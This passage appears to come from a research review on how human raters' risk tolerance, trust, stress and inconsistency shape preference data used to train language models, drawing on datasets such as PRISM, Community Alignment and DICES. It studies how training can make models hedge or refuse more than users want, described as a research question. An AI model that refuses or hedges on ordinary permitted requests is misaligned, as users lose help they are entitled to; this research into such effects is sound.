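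Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's later choices from the earlier ones, and 71% from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions. People's choices therefore contain usable information about their attitude to risk, some of which they struggle to put into words.

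However, Ellis and Huang put the choices in Claude's prompt rather than training it on them. Wang, Li and Chen found that up to 40 examples in the prompt did not help two smaller models, so the ability to use such examples may depend on the model. Ellis and Huang also measured participants' attitudes to risk with separate investment tasks. A similar study in which people chose between chatbot responses instead of lotteries would provide the missing direct evidence on how risk tolerance affects preference data.

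### Other sources of a model's caution

A model may become more cautious after training on preference labels for reasons other than its raters' temperaments. In the earlier example, unusually cautious raters shifted an even split to 57 to 43 in favour of the hedged answer. A company with perfectly representative raters could get the same split by instructing them to favour careful answers, so the labels alone would not reveal the cause.

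Instructions affect how people label preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to make people's choices follow one of two rules for comparing clips of an agent's behaviour. Training people in a rule brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question also moved choices toward the rule, but the effect was significant only for the rule that adds up the rewards within each clip. If wording alone can shift choices between clips, a page of guidelines on medical or legal questions could plausibly shift choices between responses.

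Other parts of training can make a model cautious even if no rater preferred cautious responses. Developers often include example refusals in the training data, as in the data Ouyang and colleagues used. They can also have a second model compare responses according to a written policy, in which case the caution comes from whoever wrote the policy. A commercial model has usually gone through several of these stages, so testing the finished model cannot show which one made it cautious.

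### Whether the tests measure risk tolerance

The tests may also mislead. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality inventory and 24 measures of risk preference that researchers had already used with people, to test whether the models' answers reflected the content of the questions or just a tendency to choose one end of the scale.

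Questions with opposite meanings can separate the two. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale both to "I enjoy taking risks" and to "I avoid taking risks". A researcher who used only the first statement would call the model risk-tolerant, and one who used only the second would call it risk-averse. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait and the bias from the average answers to each kind of statement:

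trait = midpoint + (forward − reversed) / 2

bias = (forward + reversed) / 2 − midpoint

In the example the trait is 3, exactly neutral, and the bias is 1. The model has agreed with everything.

On the personality inventory, bias accounted for 81–90% of the combined variation in trait and bias between models, compared with 9–16% among 20,993 people. Five of the models answered every question with the same number. The models' bias scores averaged 0.51 on the risk measures and 0.30 on the personality inventory, while the average person scored 0.09. Commercial models were less biased than open ones but still much more biased than the average person.

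The bias also made poor tests look reliable. A model's answers agreed closely with one another when all the questions pointed the same way, but the agreement fell to about zero when half were reversed. This happened with lottery tasks as well as questionnaires, because a model may tend to choose option B whether or not B is the risky one.

The objection applies to Ouyang and colleagues' results. In all four tests in the table above, a higher number or a later letter meant more risk. Fine-tuning that only made Mistral choose low numbers and early letters more often would have lowered all four scores, so the agreement between the tests is weaker support than it appears. In a fifth test, they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk and shuffled the order of the options. Every tuned version of Mistral always described itself as risk-averse. That answer is harder to explain by position,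 though it may only reflect how a careful assistant is expected to describe itself.

Meyer and colleagues compared different fine-tuned models without comparing any model before and after fine-tuning, so they did not show that fine-tuning leaves risk preferences unchanged. The direction of the bias varied between models, and they found no clear sign that fine-tuning had caused it. The change in Mistral could be a real change in its choices, a change in how it uses scales, or both.

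A habit of choosing one letter is less likely to explain Wang, Li and Chen's lottery results, because it could not reproduce a formula's choices in over 90% of new pairs unless the preferred option was nearly always in the same place. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a different test, in which questions vary both how risky an option is and how much more it pays on average. Each question also includes an answer that is wrong for reasons unrelated to risk, which helps identify models that are not responding to the content.

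### Separating raters' caution from their instructions

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the instructions independently of the raters' risk tolerance. As in the proposed study of trust, researchers would measure the trait well before the labelling and show everyone the same pairs of responses. The responses in each pair would differ only in how much they hedged. Researchers would randomly assign half of the cautious raters and half of the risk-tolerant raters to neutral guidelines, and the rest to guidelines that favoured careful answers.

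The table uses invented effects to show what the researchers might find. Cautious and risk-tolerant raters are one standard deviation below and above the average risk tolerance, respectively, and the percentages show how often each group chooses the hedged answer.

| If the labels reflect | Cautious, neutral guidelines | Risk-tolerant, neutral guidelines | Cautious, careful guidelines | Risk-tolerant, careful guidelines |
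|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines only | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Temperament and guidelines together | 62% | 38% | 82% | 62% |
| Temperament only where guidelines are neutral | 62% | 38% | 73% | 73% |

The result in the last row would be good for developers, because clear guidelines would be enough to remove the effect of temperament. Telling it apart from the result in the middle row requires a large sample, because researchers need about four times as many raters to detect a change in the effect of temperament between the two sets of guidelines as they do to detect an overall effect of the same size.

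Raters should also estimate how likely each response is to cause harm, so that perceived risk can be distinguished from risk tolerance. When the responses propose actions, raters should say how reliably they expect the model to carry them out, since Dandekar and colleagues found that this expectation alone can change preferences.

The researchers would then train a model on each group's labels, starting all four from the same model and adding no refusals or written policies. They would count how often each one hedged when answering new questions, and test its attitude to risk with the risky option first in half of the items and second in the other half. If models trained on labels from cautious and risk-tolerant raters with the same guidelines differed, the guidelines could not be the cause. The researchers would need to repeat each training run with different random seeds, because two models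 trained on identical labels can also differ.

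## Demographic audits of feedback data

If a company's raters are on average as cautious and as trusting as its users, neither trait will skew the model much. Checking this requires information about the raters, but companies publish little of it, and public data sets mostly record age, gender and nationality, not temperament.

### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and Google's Gemini and Gemma) for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired and prepared its raters. Chalkidis found detailed information only for GPT, Claude and Llama, nearly all of it from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI disclosed nothing new about its raters between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. In the documents for Gemma and Qwen, Google and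 Alibaba did not explain how they chose raters.

The early papers describe small groups of young, educated raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Three quarters of the 19 were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree.

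Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 28 of the 115 raters behind Anthropic's published preference data supplied most of the labels. A group this small can be unusual by chance. If a company drew 28 people at random from a population and each gave the same number of labels, their average caution would differ from the population's by at least a quarter of a standard deviation about 19% of the time.

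These details may be of little use for understanding current models. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of this work, mainly to poorer countries, but Chalkidis found no acknowledgement of it in the companies' documents. Developers also rely increasingly on model-generated data, and in the latest documents surveyed from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies did not explain whether or how they used human labels. The best evidence on how groups of raters differ therefore comes from public data sets.

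### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They were born in 75 countries and included samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held about six conversations each, on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which gave a score from 1 to 100.

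The PRISM dataset was unusual in linking every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. The preferences that raters stated in the profile survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Asking raters whether they like careful answers may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will choose them.

Background had some effect on what people talked about. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and women asked about gender more than men did. About 1% of the tested links between background and topic would be significant by chance, but 11% were.

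The ranking of the 21 models also varied by region. Llama-2-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Differences in how leniently people score cannot explain these shifts, because Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by which answer each person scored higher. But some of the shifts may be due to chance, since many models were close together and the order of the top ten changed considerably when the researchers drew random samples of 100 people.

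People in different regions also asked different questions, and a model may be better at some subjects than others. Kirk and colleagues looked for questions that more than one person had asked. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants, for example, asked "Does God exist?" People still disagreed about the answers to these shared questions, so the choice of subject does not account for all the disagreement.

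The researchers also tested whether it matters who chooses the model. They drew groups of up to 100 people from the American sample, found the model each group rated highest, and measured how much everyone else liked it. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the whole sample liked less. Groups of 100 White participants chose models that the whole sample liked slightly more but non-White participants liked less. The most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, so any single choice left most people without their favourite.

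This is good evidence that the make-up of a rater pool can affect which model wins. Repeating the test with groups of cautious and risk-tolerant raters would show whether temperament has a similar effect, but the PRISM survey did not measure risk tolerance or trust.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a larger data set, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters saw four responses at a time and chose the one they preferred, under instructions to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM conversation had only one rater. This overlap lets researchers separate differences between raters from differences between prompts.

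The researchers wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but could not find enough of them. In India, 69% of the raters were men, and in the United States, 77% had completed post-secondary education. All raters needed some English, which probably excluded many less educated people outside the United States. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many never finished.

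Zhang and colleagues responded by recruiting more people from the missing groups and selecting a subset of 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the targets. These raters could still have unusual temperaments. A 60-year-old who sits through a video call to get a labelling tool working may be more patient, or more trusting of strangers, than most people of that age.

The best-known finding in the paper comes from a separate survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast. The researchers had used a model to help write responses that expressed different values. Some choices contrasted religion and tradition with reason and social change. Others contrasted "survival" values, which emphasise economic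 and physical security, with "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation.

People's choices covered the whole range, while nearly all the answers from 21 language models leaned towards reason and self-expression. In English, only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these values. For each prompt, one of the four answers was a standard one from Meta's Llama model, and Americans chose it 61% of the time. The main analysis excluded those choices because the standard answer usually resembled one of the others, which would have given that side two chances of being chosen. This leaves an average of five or six choices to place each American on two scales. With so few choices, chance alone would spread people's scores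 widely, whereas each model's score is an average over all the prompts. The exclusion also removes the cases where people preferred what a typical model would write. However, chance cannot explain why almost every model leaned the same way.

When models respond similarly, an audit can miss the effects of raters' temperament. If every response hedges equally, cautious and risk-tolerant raters cannot show their different preferences. The audit could then find no effect of risk tolerance, even though the trait would affect ratings if one response were direct.

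Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sets of four responses included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They then had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM's prompts as if it always preferred traditional values, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the labels. With PRISM's original responses, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with the untrained one. With the deliberately varied responses, it did so in 81%. This shows that a consistent preference can almost disappear when the responses are too alike. Because the labels came from a model, the experiment does not show what human raters prefer.

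Survival values are the closest any of these audits comes to measuring risk tolerance or trust, since the World Values Survey associates them with low trust and a concern for security. But a person who prefers a thrifty travel plan may simply have little money. The researchers did not ask participants how willing they were to take risks or how much they trusted other people.

### Judgments of toxicity and safety

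Researchers studied how raters differ in labelling toxicity before they studied how raters differ in judging chatbots. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises some of this work, including a finding by Goyal and co-authors that African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters in neither group. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and co-authors, 2022) linked toxicity labels to raters' beliefs as well as their identities. This brought the research closer to psychology, though beliefs about race or politics are opinions rather than dispositions.

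Aroyo and colleagues applied the same approach to chatbots. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and collected far more than the usual three to five ratings of each. In the larger of their two sets, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller set, 123 Americans all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers later removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

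Because the Americans all saw the same conversations, differences between them must come from the raters. That would make the design well suited to studying temperament, although the sample is small. With the remaining 104 raters, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27 between a trait and the share of conversations a rater calls unsafe. Most effects in earlier studies of traits were weaker than that.

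Aroyo and colleagues also combined answers in a way that magnifies differences in raters' severity. Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" labeled it unsafe. Suppose one rater has a 2% chance of answering yes to each question and another has a 3% chance. If the answers are independent, the first rater will label 28% of conversations unsafe and the second 39%. Having raters choose between two responses would remove much of this difference, but DICES contains only ratings.

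Raters may also judge safety on other people's behalf. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Participants consistently rated the harm to others higher, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. Someone who is relaxed about risks to themselves may therefore still label cautiously on behalf of others, which would weaken any link between raters' risk tolerance and their labels.

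### Screening for agreement

Companies can also change the mix of temperaments in a rater pool through hiring. OpenAI had applicants for the InstructGPT work flag sensitive text and rank responses, and researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used their judgment to make the final choice, but aimed for at least 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking.

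This procedure could select for a disposition that nobody measured. OpenAI wanted raters with "a high propensity to detect and respond to sensitive content", and defined sensitive content as anything that could cause strong negative feelings. An applicant who is alert to possible harm would probably notice more of this content. Selecting raters who agreed with the researchers' rankings could have a similar effect if the researchers tended to prefer careful answers, or the opposite effect if they preferred direct ones.

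A small difference in agreement with the researchers can greatly change who passes the test. Suppose half the applicants are cautious and agree with the researchers on 80% of items, while the other half are risk-tolerant and agree on 70%. If the test has 40 items and the pass mark is 75%, about 84% of the cautious applicants pass but only 31% of the risk-tolerant ones do. The resulting pool is 73% cautious. In the earlier example, where cautious raters chose the hedged answer 70% of the time and risk-tolerant raters 50%, this would raise the hedged answer's share of wins from 60% to 65%.

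These numbers are invented, but the smaller DICES set gives a reason to expect a difference of this kind when raters judge safety. Experts who write rating guidelines and oversee safety testing also labelled its 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the ordinary raters' majority label on 34% of them. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. A company that hired people for agreeing with these experts would tend to get raters who call more conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues did not screen their raters this way.

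OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so screening did not obviously produce a more uniform pool. However, the two groups could still have had different preferences, since these figures only measure agreement within each group. OpenAI had both groups compare versions of its models, but the models differed so much in quality that a modest difference in caution between the groups would have been hard to see.

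Agreement with experts is a standard way to choose raters, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%), and leaving out the raters who agreed least did not improve the data. Anthropic did not filter its 2022 raters by agreement, but it favoured those who had done the most work, which could select for other traits, such as diligence.

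Whether screening for agreement is a mistake depends on whose preferences the labels should represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or decide on behalf of the public. If raters only stand in for the designers, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers, but if they are supposed to represent the public, screening for agreement removes people whose views should count.

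### Raters and the general public

None of the three public data sets includes a measure of risk tolerance or interpersonal trust, so they cannot show whether raters differ from the public in either trait.

| Data set | Raters | What the researchers recorded about them |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, use of language models, values in their own words |
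| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation, country |
| DICES | 173 and 123 | Age group, gender, ethnicity, country |

A difference could plausibly go in either direction. Online work pays irregularly, which might attract people who tolerate uncertainty. It also involves little contact with others, which might suit people who are wary of strangers. These are guesses, and different platforms may attract different people.

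There is a stronger reason to expect a difference in trust in AI, since people who have used language models tend to trust them more. In PRISM, 84% of participants had used one, either directly or inside another product, compared with about half of the Americans in De Duro and colleagues' survey. The surveys covered different countries and asked about use differently. Even so, PRISM's participants probably trusted AI more than the public did at the time, though they may not have trusted people more.

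Developers could easily check whether their raters' risk tolerance and trust differ from the public's. The General Risk Question and the usual question about trust take seconds to answer, and large national surveys already include them. With 125 raters, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting an average that was a quarter of a standard deviation away from the public's. With 40 raters, as in the InstructGPT project, the gap would have to be about 0.44 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The company would need to ask after hiring and keep the answers anonymous, because people might otherwise say what they thought the employer wanted to hear.

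### Why demographics are a poor substitute

A rater pool with the right mix of ages, genders and nationalities can be expected to have the right mix of temperaments only if demographic groups differ greatly in temperament, and the evidence suggests that they often do not. The gap in trust between Britain and Japan, for example, was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If trust follows a normal distribution in both countries, a randomly chosen Briton is more trusting than a randomly chosen Japanese person only 57% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers from each country, nationality would account for about 1.5% of the variance in trust.

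The YouGov survey showed the same pattern in people's choices between responses. Preferences for traditional or secular answers, and for survival or self-expression, varied widely within each of the five countries, but the distributions looked similar across countries. The two scales came from work on how national cultures differ, but the researchers suggest that everyday requests bring out these differences less than questions about God or abortion do. Some of the variation within countries is noise, for the reason given above, but noise would not make the national averages more alike.

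Demographics also predict little about how an individual will rate. In Li and colleagues' study of harmful prompts, ten background variables and three psychological factors together accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. The 6% reported in PRISM is the share of the variation in scores explained by features of the responses, such as length, formatting and refusals, rather than by demographics.

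Matching a pool to the population on demographics does little to correct for its raters' temperament. Suppose people become raters partly because they tolerate risk, and demographics account for 5% of the variation in risk tolerance. Giving the pool the same demographic mix as the population would remove only about 5% of the gap in risk tolerance. Matching would remove much more of the gap if it arose because young men were more risk-tolerant and the company had recruited too many of them.

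Even a clear difference between groups does not show which trait caused it. If raters over 60 chose hedged answers about painkillers more often than younger raters, they might be more cautious, or they might take more medicines and know which ones interact, or they might have less experience of chatbots and so expect more mistakes. Social experiences could also explain the difference, since Aroyo and colleagues describe their demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure.

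A lack of difference between groups also does not rule out an effect of temperament. If older raters were both more cautious and more trusting, their caution might lead them to favour hedged answers, while their trust might make them accept confident answers more readily. These effects could cancel out, so that older and younger raters made the same choices on average even though both traits affected individual labels.

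## Telling traits apart from scale use, passing states and unstable answers

Two raters can label the same responses differently without differing in their stable traits. One may have answered almost at random, been exhausted at the time, or given lower scores than the other to responses they both liked. A difference between raters is evidence of a difference in traits only if it persists across occasions and does not come from how researchers collected the answers.

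### Raters who change their answers

People often change their minds when they see the same pair of responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If each rater has a usual favourite and chooses independently each time, they pick that favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The true rate may be higher, because an answer of "about the same" the second time also counted as a change.

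When participants had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 74% of comparisons, against 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the strong preferences for their reward model. This makes the data cleaner but discards many of the close decisions in which a trait is most likely to matter.

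Some judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no score changed by more than one point. But judging similarity does not require a preference, and a one-point change could easily reverse a narrow preference.

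Random changes in raters' answers make a trait's effect harder to detect but do not create a false effect. In the earlier example, cautious raters chose the hedged answer 70% of the time and risk-tolerant raters 50%. If one label in five flips at random, the cautious raters' share falls to 62% and the other stays at 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Errors that mostly go in one direction are more serious because they can look like the effect of a trait.

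### From no opinion to a genuine preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They place answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random. A constructed preference falls between the two ends, and a rater forms it on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the wording changes. They put errors such as misreading the task in a separate category, measurement artefacts.

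A disposition could affect constructed preferences as well as genuine ones. Someone who has never thought about painkillers may still notice the risks first whenever the subject comes up. Their answers would vary but, on average, lean towards caution.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person scored nearly identical material at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. In 70 of these, the prompt was the same but the response was different, so the scores were not contradictory. Only 44 involved the same prompt, response and model.

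The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment. The rater may have had a reason for scoring the greeting differently each time, since PRISM participants may have scored each answer to an opening message relative to the others they saw.

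Li and colleagues' harm ratings contain no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters' consistency on seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three of the pairs equivalent, but 17% of raters' paired scores on these differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but 8% of the paired scores rated it more than 15 points lower than the other. They also report that 36% of all the paired scores were inconsistent, but that figure includes cases where the prompt that seemed more harmful scored much higher, as expected.

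### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation within random sets of prompts scored by the same person. A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes.

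The paper's appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13 points are how much higher the more consistent half of the raters scored harm than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time. Keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure may be the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

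The measure may also count careful distinctions as inconsistency. A rater who considers every question about weapons dangerous will give similar scores throughout the theme and look consistent, while one who distinguishes a question about medieval swords from a request for bomb-making instructions will look less consistent. The first rater may be more cautious, which would fit the correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score. A company that removed "inconsistent" raters could then unintentionally make its pool more cautious.

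Inconsistency does not seem to depend much on the traits that Li and colleagues measured, which did not include risk tolerance or interpersonal trust. Among 97 raters, eleven background variables and three psychological factors predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio. The theme of the prompt mattered much more than who rated it.

### Raters who miss a swapped choice

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose and ask them to explain the choice. Wu (2026) tried this with preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published preference data. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better.

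Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One person had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the page showed the wrong response. About 40% of participants showed some awareness at some point, including in a questionnaire after the task. Other participants did not mention a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

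The experiment also did not ask anyone to compare the same pair again. People who miss a swap are not keeping close track of their choices, but they might still make the same choice next time. For example, a cautious rater could reliably choose hedged answers without remembering each choice.

In a separate experiment that did not use the 50 participants' labels, Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's set of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the response it scored higher changed in 11% of them. The average difference between its scores for the better and worse responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

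When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller model's preference changed in 40% of new pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed it in 23%. A trait would also mainly affect close decisions, so the usual accuracy test might miss its influence. But a trait would push those decisions in a consistent direction, which Wu did not test.

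### Stress, fatigue and other passing states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that prolonged stress at work changes what raters prefer, so that people who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide come to favour responses that comfort the user immediately, validate their feelings unconditionally, and leave advice until later. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response is chosen 3 percentage points more often overall.

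Raters who work for the same contractor may read similar material on similar schedules, so their preferences could shift together, which would make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within each group correlate at 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. High agreement between raters would not rule out a shift, because strained colleagues could all shift in the same direction.

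The hypothesis leads to five predictions. Raters' preference for validating responses should grow with the time they have spent on distressing material, which only companies have the data to test. The other four concern the trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest in answers about trauma or loneliness and weakest in answers to factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing subjects.
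- Affected models should offer more validation relative to advice.
- When a user hints at suicide, affected models should respond with support more often and with a standard refusal less often.

In the proposed audit, researchers would give a model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. They would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. A pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. It could show whether the measures work but not whether raters' stress had any effect, especially since GPT-4o rather than people judged the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

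Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk so far offer predictions and no findings, and they acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers remove harmful posts, rather than from preference labelling. In *It's Up to Interpretation*, language models playing raters in different emotional states made different choices, and standard measures of agreement could not distinguish these differences from random noise. But simulated choices are weak evidence of how people in those states would choose.

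In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), each participant rated pairs of responses to 20 prompts in a short session. Participants worked faster as they went on, but their average scores did not drift. The researchers had removed distressing material, so the experiment does not test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis. Average scores could also stay the same while raters came to value different features.

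A state that lasts for months can look like a stable trait. If raters at one company are under strain all year, their labels will be skewed in the same direction in every session, and repeating the task will not show whether the cause is the strain or a trait.

### Correcting for severity

Differences in how people use a rating scale can also look like differences in temperament. The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average from their scores. In this invented example, three people rate the same three responses.

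| Rater | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Refusal | Average | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | +20, +10, −30 |
| Strict | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 | +20, +10, −30 |
| Cautious | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 | −10, +20, −10 |

The lenient and strict raters differ by 20 points on every response, but their corrected scores are identical. The cautious rater has the same average as the lenient one but still disagrees about hedging after the correction. Choices between two responses would also reveal only the disagreement about hedging, because a rater's severity shifts both scores equally.

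Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for strictness only if everyone rates the same responses or a random selection of them. If a rater gave low scores because they saw worse responses, subtracting their average would remove a real difference in quality.

Subtracting each rater's average score can also remove the effect of a disposition. A cautious person may give every prompt a high harm score because they think everything is more dangerous than other people do. Another person may share the average view of the danger but like using high numbers. The subtraction treats both as scoring habits, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

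### Rasch and item response models

Item response models come from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Rasch models are a simple family of these, and the many-facet version also accounts for the marker's severity. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies this version to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had judged for hate speech by answering ten questions about each.

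The model predicts which of two neighbouring answers a rater gives, such as "agree" or "strongly agree":

log(odds of the higher answer) = hatefulness − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each comment has a hatefulness, each question a difficulty, and each step between two answers a threshold. Difficulty varies by question because a comment has to be more extreme to count as a call for genocide than as disrespectful. In this model, a severe rater needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. If the other terms add up to 1, raters with severities of 0, 1 and 2 give the higher answer 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, respectively.

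The model can compare raters who never saw the same comments, as long as other raters link them through comments they share. The common scale for the hate speech data rests on 70 comments that each received more than 200 sets of ratings.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually assume a rater is equally severe towards everything, whatever order they see it in. A cautious rater who is generous to hedged answers and harsh on direct ones would get a middling severity that fits neither kind of answer. A rater who becomes stricter when tired would also get a single average.

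Researchers can relax these assumptions by letting severity depend on what someone is rating. Sachdeva and Boudol did this to test whether the severity of nine language models changed with the group a comment targeted or with the order of the questions. The same method could test whether people's severity towards hedged answers depends on their risk tolerance, which would directly estimate the interaction between trait and response.

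### Shrinking each rater's correction

When each person has rated only a few responses, estimates of their severity are unreliable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, addresses this with per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts from a reward model's scores and fits a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

The offset represents severity, while the slope shows whether the rater spreads their scores out or keeps them close together. PEBS then pulls each rater's estimates towards the average, according to how reliable they are:

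weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for raters' true offsets and 20 points for the noise in a single rating. A rater has given four ratings that average 16 points higher than expected. The error variance of that average is 400/4 = 100, the same as the variance between raters, so the weight is 0.5 and the correction is 8 points. After 16 ratings with the same average, the weight would be 0.8 and the correction 12.8 points.

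With 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.52 points to 23.33, a fall of 8.58%. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the improvement came from severity. The method made predictions worse when a person had given only three ratings and started to help at about five. With all the data, predictions still got worse for 28% of participants.

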